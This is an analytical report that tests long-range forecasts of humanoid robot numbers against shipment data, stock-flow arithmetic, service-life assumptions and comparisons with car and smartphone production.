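# Checking installed-base forecasts of embodied AI against production, lifetime and diffusion constraints

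## What the forecasts say and what they count

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that acts through a machine in the physical world, such as a humanoid robot, a robotic arm, a driverless car or a drone. Banks, consultancies and market-research firms publish long-range forecasts of how many of these machines there will be. Most cover humanoids, which are robots shaped roughly like people so that they can work in places designed for people. In 2026, factories worldwide are making tens of thousands of humanoids a year. Forecasts for 2050 and 2060 range from 300 million to 3 billion humanoids in use.

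Anyone can check the arithmetic of a forecast for 2050 before the outcome is known. A given number of robots in use implies a certain yearly output, which requires factories, parts and buyers, and there is past data on all three. The check only works if it is clear what the forecaster counted, and the published figures are harder to compare than they look.

### Stocks, flows and doublings

The installed base is the number of machines in use at a given date, while shipments are the new machines delivered in a year. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, recorded 542,000 industrial robots installed in 2024. Five million now operate in factories (International Federation of Robotics, 2026), so the installed base is about nine times annual installations (own calculation). The ratio is much smaller for a young product, because most of the machines ever made are recent.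 If shipments double every year, the installed base at the end of a year is only about twice that year's shipments, even if no machine has ever been retired (own calculation).

Growth is compound when each year's increase is a percentage of the total already reached, so the increases get bigger. A quantity that starts at N₀ and grows by a share g each year reaches N₀ × (1 + g)^t after t years. It doubles every ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years, which is about 2.1 years at 40% annual growth and 1.1 years at 86%. Forecasters usually quote a compound annual growth rate (CAGR), the constant rate that would take their first figure to their last.

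### The main forecasts

Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) forecasts just over 1 billion humanoids in use by 2050, about 930 million of them in industrial and commercial work and only 80 million in homes. Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026) forecasts 3 billion in operation by 2060, with households owning 62% of them. UBS expects far fewer, 300 million by 2050. Zhang (2025), in *World to Have 300 Million Humanoid Robots by 2050, UBS Report Says*, reports that figure and UBS's forecast of yearly demand.

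The headline forecast in Citi's *The Rise of AI Robots* (2024) covers only humanoids. Citi Institute's podcast on the same research, also titled *The Rise of AI Robots*, gives a much larger total that includes AI robots of every kind.

Other firms forecast only shipments. The consultancy Roland Berger models a baseline and an optimistic scenario in *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026). The research firm Berg Insight forecasts shipments to 2040, as reported in AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026). Two other market researchers, Omdia and IDC, forecast less far ahead. Omdia's figures are reported in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026), and IDC's are in its own *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026).

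| Source | Date | Machines | Stock or flow | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | May 2025 | Humanoids | Stock | About 1 billion in 2050 |
| Morgan Stanley, earlier milestone | 2025 | Humanoids | Stock | 13 million in 2035 |
| Bank of America Institute | March 2026 | Humanoids | Stock | 300 million in 2040; 3 billion in 2060 |
| Bank of America Institute | March 2026 | Humanoids | Flow | 1.2 million in 2030; 10 million in 2035 |
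| UBS, reported by Zhang | July 2025 | Humanoids | Stock | 2 million in 2035; over 300 million in 2050 |
| UBS, reported by Zhang | July 2025 | Humanoids | Flow | 86 million in 2050 |
| Citi Institute | 2025 | All AI robots | Stock | Over 1 billion in 2035; 4 billion in 2050 |
| Citi | November 2024 | Humanoids | Stock | Almost 650 million in 2050 |
| Roland Berger, baseline | 2026 | Humanoids | Flow | 1 million in 2030; 10 million in 2035; 30 million in 2040; 100 million in 2050 |
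| Roland Berger, optimistic | 2026 | Humanoids | Flow | 3 million in 2030; 30 million in 2035; 60 million in 2040; 200 million in 2050 |
| Berg Insight, reported by AZoRobotics | September 2026 | Humanoids | Flow | 26 million in 2040 |
| Omdia, reported by Shanghai Municipal Government | January 2026 | Humanoids | Flow | 2.6 million in 2035 |
| IDC | April 2026 | Humanoids | Flow | Over 510,000 in 2030 |

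Forecasts of the number of humanoids in use in 2050 differ by a factor of more than three. The spread is wider for shipments in 2035, where Roland Berger's optimistic scenario is more than eleven times Omdia's figure. Forecasts differ even for 2030. IDC expects half a million that year. Smart Analytics Global, another research firm, also expects 500,000, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. Bank of America expects more than twice as many, and Roland Berger between two and six times as many.

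### What goes into a total

Citi's forecast of 4 billion AI robots includes household cleaning robots and driverless cars, so it isn't comparable with Morgan Stanley's 1 billion for the same year. The comparable Citi figure is 650 million humanoids, which is lower than Morgan Stanley's. Citi's growth multiples show that it counts more than humanoids. Citi Institute describes the 4 billion as twelvefold growth, which implies a starting count of about 330 million AI robots (own calculation), when the world had only thousands of humanoids. Dividing Citi's more precise 2035 figure of 1.3 billion by the stated fourfold growth gives nearly the same starting count.

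"Humanoid" is a loose category. Roland Berger sorts the machines into advanced models, 165 to 180 cm tall and priced at $20,000 to $30,000 in 2035, and entry-level models of 120 to 140 cm at $8,000 to $10,000. A forecast that counts only full-size machines covers a narrower range of products than one that counts both. Counterpoint Research (2026), which tracks shipments by maker, found that more than 60% of humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 still went to entertainment, performance, data collection and research, where small models dominate. Its ranking of makers also includes Galbot, a Chinese company whose S1 robot has two arms and rolls on wheels.

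Morgan Stanley's separate forecast for China puts shipments at 446,000 in 2030, but this covers only external sales, according to a news item carried by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). It excludes prototypes, pre-order trials and robots that makers use themselves. That is a large omission if makers become their own biggest customers, and Bank of America Institute already sees the industry splitting between companies that use robots in their own factories and companies that sell or rent them out.

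### Shipments reported as robots in service

Even professional work sometimes confuses the number of robots in service (a stock) with the number shipped each year (a flow). EY's *Why it's time to get ready for humanoid robots* (2025) cites a Bank of America estimate that 10 million humanoids "will be in service by 2035", but the bank's figure is for shipments in that year alone. The bank forecasts annual shipments rising from 20,000 in 2025 to 1.2 million in 2030 and 10 million in 2035. Shipments over those eleven years total about 29 million (own calculation). If few of those robots had been retired by then, the number in service would be nearly three times what EY reports.

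The reverse mistake does more damage, because reading a forecast of 1 billion robots in use as yearly sales would overstate the factories required many times over. The earliest number in a series can quickly reveal either mistake. EY gives 18,000 humanoids in use in 2025, but the whole industry shipped about that many that year, so the series almost certainly counts annual shipments.

Running totals can also mislead. AgiBot, the Chinese company that ships the most humanoids, had produced 20,000 of them by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That total spans several years and includes any robots that have since broken or gone into storage, so it is neither a year's shipments nor the number in use.

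### Where the count stands

Estimates for 2025 mostly fall between 13,000 and 20,000 humanoid robots. Omdia's estimate is about 13,000, Counterpoint Research's is 16,000 (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*), IDC's is just over 18,000, and Bank of America's is 20,000. Wang (2026), in *Humanoid robot production surges*, cites Interact Analysis figures that put production slightly above 20,000, but adds that only around 10% of those robots went into real-world applications. That would be about 2,000 robots, so Roland Berger's remark that deployments still number in the dozens looks out of date even if only real-world applications count as deployment.

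*Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use. This much lower figure comes from a narrower count, which excludes consumer and military machines.

Some of the spread depends on whether a count records robots built, shipped or sold. Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, takes three figures for 2025 from the listing prospectus of Unitree, AgiBot's main rival: 5,716 humanoids built, 5,511 shipped and 5,215 booked as sales. The lowest is 9% below the highest, a gap far smaller than a factor of two. The larger disagreements probably come from the small makers and from which machines each count includes. In Omdia's count, which Fortune (2026) breaks down by company, AgiBot and Unitree shipped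 more than 5,000 each, and all other makers together shipped under 3,000.

The counts for the first half of 2026 are further apart:

- Smart Analytics Global has 19,100.
- Counterpoint has just over 22,000.
- IDC has nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*.
- A Chinese industry alliance claims over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone, a figure that ChinaTechNews (2026) sets beside the Western estimates.
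- The China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100, named by Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, has more than 40,000 from China, or 97% of the world total. That makes about 41,000 worldwide (own calculation).

The highest figure, a world total of 41,000 robots, deserves the least weight. Liao points out that the committee behind it did not disclose how it counted. Counterpoint does publish figures by maker, and it attributes about 19,000 robots to the top five companies. If those figures are right, all other companies together would have to account for more than 20,000 robots to reach 41,000, but Counterpoint finds roughly 3,000 (own calculation).

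In figures released on 4 December 2026, Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the year so far, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Robots serving people in parks, shops and other public places supplied most of the growth. Shipments would have to reach about 12,000 in the last quarter to meet Counterpoint's August projection of over 50,000 for the full year. They would have to reach about 52,000 to meet Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 (own calculation), which looks very unlikely unless the bank is counting something broader.

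### Why the growth rate matters more than the starting count

A twofold disagreement about how many robots exist today matters little to a forecast for 2050 if growth is exponential. Doubling the starting count moves the whole curve earlier by one doubling time without changing its shape. Bank of America's path from 20,000 shipments in 2025 to 10 million in 2035 implies growth of 86% a year. At that rate, shipments would reach 10 million about 13 months sooner if the true figure for 2025 were 40,000, and about 13 months later if it were 10,000.

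An error in the growth rate compounds instead. UBS's forecast reflects growth of 40% a year for 25 years. Starting from 20,000 shipments in 2025, the results for 2050 are as follows (own calculation, with constant growth throughout):

| Shipments in 2025 | Yearly growth | Shipments in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 40% | 90 million |
| 40,000 | 40% | 180 million |
| 20,000 | 30% | 14 million |
| 20,000 | 50% | 505 million |

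Raising or lowering the growth rate by ten percentage points changes the result about sixfold, while doubling the starting count only doubles it. No market grows at a constant rate for 25 years, so a forecast's accuracy depends largely on how well it predicts the slowdown.

Small errors in dates also affect growth rates. Berg Insight's forecast, as AZoRobotics reports it, has shipments growing 63.7% a year, from 16,000 in 2026 to 26 million in 2040. That rate matches fifteen years of growth from 2025, but the stated period is fourteen years, which requires about 70% a year (own calculation).

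Measuring growth between two counts that used different rules can give a badly wrong rate. Liao cites a separate report that put China's shipments for all of 2025 at about 14,400, and warns against comparing that figure with the 40,000 for the first half of 2026. Doubling the half-year figure and comparing it with the 2025 count would suggest that shipments grew more than fivefold in a year (own calculation). Counterpoint Research, which uses its own series for both years, expects them to roughly triple.

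## Working out the yearly production a forecast implies

Converting a forecast of robots in use into yearly production takes simple arithmetic, but it requires two inputs that forecasters often leave out: how long the robots last, and how the number in use changes between now and the forecast date.

### From shipments to stock and back

The number of machines in use changes only when new ones arrive or old ones leave:

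stock next year = stock now + shipments − retirements

The full form of this identity follows each year's production separately. Let F(t) be the shipments of year t, and let s(a) be the share of one year's machines still in use at age a, which is the survival curve. The stock at the end of year t is then

S(t) = F(t) × s(0) + F(t−1) × s(1) + F(t−2) × s(2) + …

Many national statistical offices use this calculation, which they call the perpetual inventory method, to estimate a country's stock of buildings and equipment from past investment. Industrial ecologists, who track materials through the economy, use it to estimate the stock of metals in products. Pauliuk, Wood and Hertwich (2015) show in *Dynamic Models of Fixed Capital Stocks and Their Application in Industrial Ecology* that the two models are technically identical.

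To test a forecast, the sum has to run backwards. Moving the survivors of earlier years to the other side gives

F(t) × s(0) = S(t) − [F(t−1) × s(1) + F(t−2) × s(2) + …]

This year's shipments must fill the gap between the forecast stock and whatever is left of earlier production. Suppose that a robot lasts exactly three years and that a forecaster expects 10, 30, 60, 100 and again 100 robots in use at the end of five successive years (own calculation):

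| Year | In use | Retirements | Shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| 5 | 100 | 20 | 20 |

In year 4 the factory has to build 50 robots to raise the number in use by 40. In year 5 its output drops by 60%, although the number in use stays the same.

Production can be calculated year by year because each year adds only one unknown. *Stocks and Lifetime Models*, from the documentation of flodym, a Python library for material flows, describes this as solving a triangular system of equations. But the procedure needs the stock for every year, and a bank typically publishes it for only one or two. Two stock figures determine the total net addition between them but not its timing, so the path between them has to be assumed, and that assumption can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Müller, Hilty and Widmer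 (2014) reviewed 60 such models in *Modeling Metal Stocks and Flows* and found that they share the same basic principles but extrapolate very differently, along constant, linear, exponential or logistic paths.

### Shortcuts for a fixed service life

If every robot lasts exactly L years, the robots retiring this year are the ones shipped L years ago. When shipments grow by a constant percentage p each year, their continuous growth rate is g = ln(1 + p), and shipments L years ago were smaller by a factor of e^(−gL). Therefore

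retirements ÷ shipments = e^(−gL)

At 41% growth a year, retirements equal 18% of shipments if robots last five years and only 3% if they last ten. At 10% growth, the shares are 62% and 39% (own calculation). As an industry's growth slows, replacing retired robots therefore takes up much more of its production capacity.

Adding up the last L years of shipments gives the stock:

S = F × (1 − e^(−gL)) ÷ (1 − e^(−g))

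As growth approaches zero, the fraction approaches L, so a constant stock S needs a yearly output of S/L. Keeping 300 million robots in use takes 30 million new ones a year if they last ten years, and 60 million if they last five.

S/L is also useful while the stock is still growing. If every robot lasts L years, the robots in use at the end of a year are the ones shipped in the last L years, so shipments over those years must average S/L however the stock grows. A billion robots in 2050 that each last ten years would require building an average of 100 million a year from 2041 to 2050. The growth path affects only how that output is spread across the decade. Real robots retire at various ages, so the rule is approximate, but it is a good first check because it needs no growth rate.

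The calculations below use whole years, count each year's shipments in full at the end of that year, and treat any stated service life as fixed.

### Forecasts that give both stock and sales

UBS forecasts both annual demand for humanoids and the number in use in 2050, so the two figures can be checked for consistency. The bank expects annual demand to rise from 15,000 humanoids in 2025 to 86 million in 2050, according to *UBS examines opportunities from humanoid robots for the tech sector* (2025). That is growth of 41.4% a year. If growth is constant, sales from 2025 to 2050 total about 294 million robots (own calculation). Zhang reports that UBS forecasts over 300 million in use in 2050.

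| Service life | In use in 2050 if sales grow 41.4% a year (own calculation) |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 242 million |
| 10 years | 285 million |
| No robot ever retires | 294 million |

On this path the forecast stock is slightly larger than the number of robots ever sold, though rounding and the starting count could explain the difference. By 2026 UBS expected demand of 30,000 robots that year, according to the title of Tiger Brokers' *UBS Predicts Humanoid Robot Demand to Reach 30,000 Units by 2026*. If annual sales grew at a constant rate from there to 86 million, about 305 million robots would be sold in total, which still leaves very little room for retirements.

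UBS's forecast doesn't quite follow constant growth. UBS's *Greater China Conference 2026* puts more than 2 million humanoids in use by 2035, but annual sales growing 41.4% a year from 15,000 would put only 1.6 million in use by then, even if none were retired. If sales grew fast enough to total 2 million robots by 2035, and then grew about 39% a year to reach 86 million in 2050, they would add up to about 308 million. If robots last eleven years, 300 million of them would still be in use in 2050 (own calculation).

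A sharper surge in sales would change the answer much more. Phyllis Wang, an analyst at UBS Securities, told reporters that humanoids may not have their "electric vehicle moment" before 2030, and defined it as sales going from a million to tens of millions within five years. Constant growth of 41.4% would take sales from 1 million to only 5.6 million in that time. An alternative scenario starts with 2 million robots in use in 2035. Sales rise from 1 million in 2036 to 20 million in 2041, then grow steadily to 86 million in 2050. About 486 million robots would have been sold by 2050, and a stock of 300 million would imply a service life of between four and five years (own calculation).

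So the same published endpoints fit a robot lifetime of eleven years or one of less than five. The figures don't contradict each other, but anyone using them to plan factories or recycling also needs UBS's numbers for the years in between.

The same method can estimate a service life that a forecaster hasn't stated. Morgan Stanley has a separate model for robots of every kind, including drones, driverless vehicles and household machines. Wallstreetcn's *Morgan Stanley's Heavyweight Robotics Yearbook (Part One)* (2025) gives the model's forecast as sales of 600 million robots in 2040 and 1.4 billion in 2050, when 6.5 billion would be in operation. If sales rise in a straight line between those dates, they total 6.2 billion over the last five years and 7.2 billion over the last six, so the average robot lasts a little over five years. Constant percentage growth gives about five and a half (own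 calculation). Dividing 6.5 billion by 1.4 billion gives 4.6 years, which is too short because sales were lower in earlier years. Small drones and household robots probably lower this average, so it's weak evidence about humanoids.

### Joining a shipment forecast to a stock forecast

Bank of America Institute publishes yearly shipments up to 2035 and a stock for 2040. The shipments are as follows:

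| Year | Shipments | Growth on the year before (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20,000 | |
| 2026 | 90,000 | 350% |
| 2027 | 290,000 | 222% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 72% |
| 2029 | 800,000 | 60% |
| 2030 | 1.2 million | 50% |
| 2031 | 1.8 million | 50% |
| 2032 | 2.7 million | 50% |
| 2033 | 4.5 million | 67% |
| 2034 | 7 million | 56% |
| 2035 | 10 million | 43% |

The bank then expects 300 million robots in use in 2040. Even if none of the roughly 29 million robots shipped by 2035 has retired, makers have to ship another 271 million in five years, an average of 54 million a year after 10 million in 2035. If shipments grow by a constant percentage, the rate has to be 63% a year (own calculation, with no retirements):

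| Growth after 2035 | Shipments in 2040 | In use in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing from 40% to 20% a year | 37 million | 154 million |
| 43% a year, as in 2035 | 59 million | 194 million |
| 63% a year | 115 million | 300 million |

Annual growth, which has slowed to 43%, would have to rise to about 63% and stay there, when the industry is already making 10 million robots a year. If output instead rose by the same number of robots each year, production in 2040 would be lower, at about 84 million, but output would have to more than double in 2036. If robots last ten years, replacing retired ones adds little to the required production, because few are old enough to retire by 2040. If they last five years, every robot shipped by 2035 will have been retired by then, and shipments have to grow 67% a year to reach 131 million in 2040 (own calculation).

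Growth could speed up again if a second market opened. The bank expects industry and services to adopt humanoids first and household use to accelerate quickly afterwards. A large household market in the late 2030s would produce roughly this growth pattern, but the shipment forecast shows no sign of it by 2035. The bank's forecast of 300 million robots in 2040 therefore depends on a further claim about households, and accepting its forecast of 10 million shipments in 2035 gives a reader no particular reason to accept that claim.

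The bank forecasts 3 billion units in 2060, up from 300 million twenty years earlier, which requires an average net addition of 135 million a year. If each unit lasts ten years, total production would have to average 300 million a year through the 2050s (own calculation).

### Forecasts that give only the stock

Morgan Stanley's humanoid forecast has two published points: 13 million in use in 2035, according to *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley* (2025), and about 1 billion in 2050. The difference is 987 million robots over fifteen years. Three simple paths between those points make very different demands on factories (own calculation, net additions only):

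| Path of the stock | In use in 2040 | Added in 2036 | Added in 2050 | Most added in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 342 million | 66 million | 66 million | 66 million, every year |
| Logistic, ceiling 1.1 billion | 111 million | 7 million | 49 million | About 122 million, in 2045 |
| Constant growth, 34% a year | 55 million | 4 million | 251 million | 251 million, in 2050 |

The logistic path is an S-shaped curve on which the stock grows fastest when it reaches half its ceiling. With an assumed ceiling of 1.1 billion, the curve through Morgan Stanley's two points is steepest in late 2044, when the stock grows at a rate of about 123 million a year. With a ceiling of 2 billion, growth would instead peak in 2050, at about 168 million a year (own calculation).

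Morgan Stanley's own description of adoption doesn't fit a straight-line path starting in 2035. The bank quotes Adam Jonas, who led its research on cars and shared mobility, as expecting adoption to be "relatively slow until the mid-2030s" and to accelerate in the late 2030s and 2040s.

The years before 2035 also make the linear path less plausible. According to The Next Web (2026), Morgan Stanley expects China's humanoid shipments to rise from 50,000 in 2026 to 446,000 in 2030. Chinese makers now supply nearly the whole market, so those shipments can approximate the world total. To have 13 million robots in use by 2035, with none retired, makers would have to raise shipments by about 63% a year after 2030, to roughly 5 million in 2035 (own calculation). The linear path would then require 66 million in 2036, while the logistic and constant-growth paths continue from the 2035 level without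 a jump.

The bank's revenue forecast for 2050 gives a rough check on that year's production. The bank forecasts revenue of $4.7 trillion, at prices of $50,000 in high-income countries and as little as $15,000 elsewhere. Dividing the revenue by each price gives between 94 million and 313 million robots sold that year (own calculation). In *The Rise of the Humanoid Economy* (Jonas and Zhong, 2025), Jonas describes the rounded figure of $5 trillion as the "replacement value" of units sold into a population of a billion. This can't be the value of the whole stock, because $5 trillion spread over a billion robots is $5,000 each, a third of the lowest price.

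With a ten-year life, total production in 2050, including replacements, is about 87 million robots on the logistic path and 265 million with constant growth. The logistic figure falls just short of the range implied by the revenue. The constant-growth figure falls within it but implies an average price of about $17,700, so nearly all the robots would have to sell at close to the lowest price. A logistic path with a five-year life gives about 210 million robots at $22,000 each (own calculation). The revenue forecast therefore fits either robots that wear out fairly quickly or a market still growing fast in 2050, but is hard to reconcile with long-lived robots in a nearly full market.

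During 2026, the bank raised its forecast of China's humanoid shipments for that year from 14,000 to 28,000, and later to 50,000. In May it raised its forecast for the 2050 market by 60%, to $7.5 trillion, but kept the stock at 1 billion robots, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). Higher prices or a wider definition of the market could explain the increase without any more factories. It could also mean that robots are scrapped sooner and more are sold each year, which would require many more factories.

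### Turning shipments into a stock

Roland Berger forecasts only shipments, so here the calculation runs forwards. Between its figures for 2040 and 2050, Roland Berger also gives one for 2045: 60 million humanoids in the baseline scenario and 120 million in the optimistic one. Straight lines between the published dates give the following stocks (own calculation):

| Service life | In use in 2050, baseline | In use in 2050, optimistic |
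|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 420 million | 840 million |
| 10 years | 660 million | 1.32 billion |
| No robot ever retires | 805 million | 1.67 billion |

The published points are close enough together that how we interpolate between them hardly matters. Assuming constant percentage growth lowers the ten-year results by about 2.5%. Service life matters far more, since extending it from five years to ten increases the stock by more than half.

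With a ten-year life, Roland Berger's baseline is almost the same as Citi's forecast of 650 million humanoids, and its optimistic scenario is well above Morgan Stanley's billion. Roland Berger's baseline has sales of 100 million in 2050, close to UBS's 86 million, yet it puts more than twice as many robots in use because it has higher sales in earlier years. Roland Berger expects makers to ship 30 million robots in 2040, while constant growth to UBS's 2050 figure gives fewer than 3 million that year (own calculation).

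Roland Berger's market is also closer to maturity by 2050 than UBS's. Its baseline shipments grow by about 11% a year in the late 2040s, so if robots last ten years, 30 million of the 100 million shipped in 2050 replace old ones. On the constant-growth path to UBS's figure, with the same service life, fewer than 3 million of the 86 million robots shipped that year are replacements (own calculation).

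### The forecasts on one scale

Cars and smartphones show how large these outputs are. Manufacturers worldwide made 96.4 million motor vehicles in 2025, according to *Auto industry growth shifted east in 2025 amid global repositioning* from OICA, the industry's international association. Eurometal's *Asia drives global car production growth* puts passenger car production at 78.7 million. Smartphone makers shipped 1.26 billion phones in 2025 (IDC, 2026), but IDC expects a memory shortage to cut shipments to just over 1 billion in 2026 (*Smartphone Market Insights*, 2026).

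The table compares the humanoid forecasts, assuming a ten-year service life for each. The final-year sales figures for UBS and Roland Berger are those firms' own forecasts, and the other outputs are this report's calculations. The UBS path passes through 2 million robots in use in 2035, and the Bank of America path assumes that shipments grow at a constant rate after 2035.

| Forecast | In use | Average yearly output in the ten years before | Output in the final year | Final year ÷ passenger cars made in 2025 |
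|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America, 2040 | 300 million | 30 million | 116 million | 1.5 |
| UBS, 2050 | 300 million | 30 million | 86 million | 1.1 |
| Roland Berger baseline, 2050 | 660 million | 66 million | 100 million | 1.3 |
| Roland Berger optimistic, 2050 | 1.32 billion | 132 million | 200 million | 2.5 |
| Morgan Stanley, logistic, 2050 | 1 billion | 100 million | 87 million | 1.1 |
| Morgan Stanley, constant growth, 2050 | 1 billion | 100 million | 265 million | 3.4 |

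In every row, yearly production of humanoids ends up higher than the world's current yearly production of passenger cars. The largest output, 265 million, is about a fifth of the number of smartphones shipped in 2025, so at least one product is already made in larger numbers. But cars are a more useful comparison than smartphones, because Roland Berger's full-size humanoid weighs 65 to 80 kg and has 25 to 35 actuators, the motorised units that move its joints.

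Yearly production can peak before the forecast's final year. On Morgan Stanley's logistic path, output reaches about 128 million robots in 2046 and then falls by almost a third in four years, because net growth slows faster than replacement demand rises (own calculation). Factories built for the peak would be partly idle while the number of robots in use was still rising.

The Bank of America and UBS forecasts have the same stock of robots and the same ten-year average, but Bank of America's date is ten years earlier. To meet its forecast, humanoid makers would have to increase production from tens of thousands of robots in 2026 to one and a half times today's car output fourteen years later.

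## How long robots last and how many must be replaced

The comparison with car production assumes that every humanoid lasts ten years, but most are too new for anyone to know whether they will. Smart Analytics Global estimates that makers shipped 16,500 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, up 347% on a year earlier, according to Modern Robotics' *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026). At that growth rate, most humanoids in use are less than a year old, so evidence on service life has to come from parts, makers' cost models and older kinds of machine.

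### Survival curves

The calculations so far give every robot a fixed life of L years, which is the simplest survival curve s(a). With exponential retirement, the same share of the machines in use retires every year, whatever their age:

s(a) = e^(−a/L)

L is now the average life. This curve suits machines that mostly fail by accident. Machines that wear out need a curve on which the risk of retirement rises with age, and the usual choice is the Weibull curve:

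s(a) = exp(−(a/λ)^m), with an average life of L = λ × Γ(1 + 1/m)

The parameter λ sets the timescale, m sets the shape, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When m is 1, the curve is exponential. When m is above 1, machines become more likely to be retired as they age. When m is below 1, the risk of retirement is highest at the start, as happens when faulty units fail early and sound ones keep working.

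The three curves below all have an average life of ten years (own calculation, with continuous growth):

| Curve | Retired by age 5 | Still in use after 15 years | Replacements ÷ shipments at 41% growth | Replacements ÷ shipments at 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed life | 0% | 0% | 3% | 39% |
| Weibull, m = 3 | 9% | 9% | 7% | 41% |
| Exponential | 39% | 22% | 23% | 51% |

While an industry is growing fast, most of its machines are young, so early failures affect the number in use far more than the long lives of a few survivors. On the constant-growth path to UBS's 86 million sales in 2050, a fixed ten-year life leaves 285 million robots in use. If a tenth of the robots in use retired each year instead, the average life would still be ten years, but only 237 million would be in use (own calculation). Once the installed base has been constant for long enough, makers replace S/L machines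 a year whatever the retirement curve, where S is the installed base and L is the average life in years.

### Wear, obsolescence and new parts

An owner may retire a machine because it no longer works or to get a better one. *Beyond 2050* (Le Bihan, Lapi and Halloy, 2025) compares published estimates of how long solar panels last. Most put the average at about 30 years, based on how slowly a panel's output declines. An estimate that also allows for breakdowns and for owners' economic reasons to replace a panel puts it at 15 years.

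The American company Figure has already retired one humanoid model because it became obsolete. Its Figure 02 robots loaded sheet metal at a BMW plant for ten hours every weekday. *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of running time, about six months of such shifts (own calculation), and mentions "minimal hardware failures" without giving a number. After releasing Figure 03, the company began retiring every Figure 02, roughly a year and a half after first getting Figure 02 running (own calculation). We can therefore infer little from their retirement about how long the robots could have worked. Early retirements like this should become less common once designs stabilize, which Roland Berger expects to begin around 2028 or 2029.

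A robot can also outlast many of its parts. At BMW, the forearm failed more often than any other part, and Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots: Crossing the chasm from concept to commercial reality* recommends joints, and even whole limbs, that technicians can swap quickly. A robot with a new forearm still counts as the same robot in the installed base, so the repair increases the number of forearms that manufacturers must make but not the number of robots.

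### Industrial robots and smartphones

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) assumes that industrial robots last 12 years, so it estimates the number in use by adding up the last 12 years of installations (Müller, 2025, *World Robotics 2025*). Japan is the exception, because its national association supplies its own count. A pilot study with major manufacturers in 2000 suggested that the average could be closer to 15 years. Tax rules use much shorter lifetimes, five years in the United States and five or six in Germany, but Müller thinks these are too short because owners can refurbish robots. He expects low-cost robots to last less than five years.

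The IFR's totals can't show how long robots last. The number of industrial robots in use rose from 4,281,585 in 2023 (The Robot Report, *IFR World Robotics report says 4M robots are operating in factories globally*, 2024) to 4,663,698 in 2024 (IFR, *Executive summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots*, 2025). Factories installed 542,000 in 2024, which implies that about 160,000 retired (own calculation). But that figure comes almost entirely from applying the 12-year rule to the number installed in 2012, not from a count of the robots that owners scrapped.

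Smartphones may be a better guide to household robots, if the robots improve as quickly. In *Modeling Technological Deployment and Renewal*, Le Bihan, Lapi and Halloy (2025) use an average phone life of 3.7 years because it fits the sales data best. Sales of new phones in the 2020s suggest 4.5 years, a difference they attribute to the growing second-hand market. They estimate that the number of phones in use will level off at 6.94 billion. Dividing this by the 1.26 billion phones shipped in 2025 gives 5.5 years (own calculation). Phones therefore seem to be lasting longer as the market matures, which reduces replacement demand.

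### What is known about humanoids

Hands are the weakest part so far. Roland Berger says that advanced hands last less than a year in volume use. Dong Qinpeng, who leads robot development at the warehouse automation company Geek+, says that a warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, while hands from leading suppliers last for 300,000 to 500,000 grasps (quoted in 彭, 2026, *人形机器人的寿命短板*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai). At that rate, a hand would last one to two months (own calculation), and these are simple hands with few independent joints.

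Another robot company told Yicai that a leading supplier's hands broke after lifting 5 kg about 50 times. The supplier called this an isolated case and said its hands had lasted up to a million cycles in tests under load. A warehouse robot would make even a million grasps in only 100 to 125 days (own calculation). Dong says two-finger grippers have essentially no problem with service life but can't handle the full range of goods in a warehouse.

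Short-lived hands could make a robot uneconomic before the rest of it wears out. Roland Berger expects the components of an advanced humanoid to cost $11,000 in 2035, including about $1,400 for the hands. If hands still lasted only a year, nine replacement sets over a ten-year life would cost $12,600, more than all the original components. Maintaining a fleet of a billion robots would require a billion new pairs of hands a year, but only 100 million new robots (own calculation).

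There is less evidence on other joints. Reflex Robotics wants its joints to last 20 million bends, according to Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные* (2026), a summary of an article in The Economist. At 10,000 bends a day, a joint that met this target would last five and a half years (own calculation). Roland Berger describes bearing wear in continuous walking as unproven. *Renaissance of hardware*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA, finds that actuators, gears, batteries and sensors only partly meet industry's requirements for robustness and service life.

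Batteries will also need replacing, because most humanoids run for only two to four hours on a charge, according to McKinsey. A robot that works one shift, or 2,000 hours a year, would need 500 to 1,000 charges a year, and one that works about 22 hours a day, or 8,000 hours a year, would need 2,000 to 4,000. Assuming a battery lasts 1,000 charges, the owner would replace it every one to two years for single-shift work and every three to six months for near-continuous work (own calculation). Roland Berger warns that charging in 30 to 60 minutes shortens battery life.

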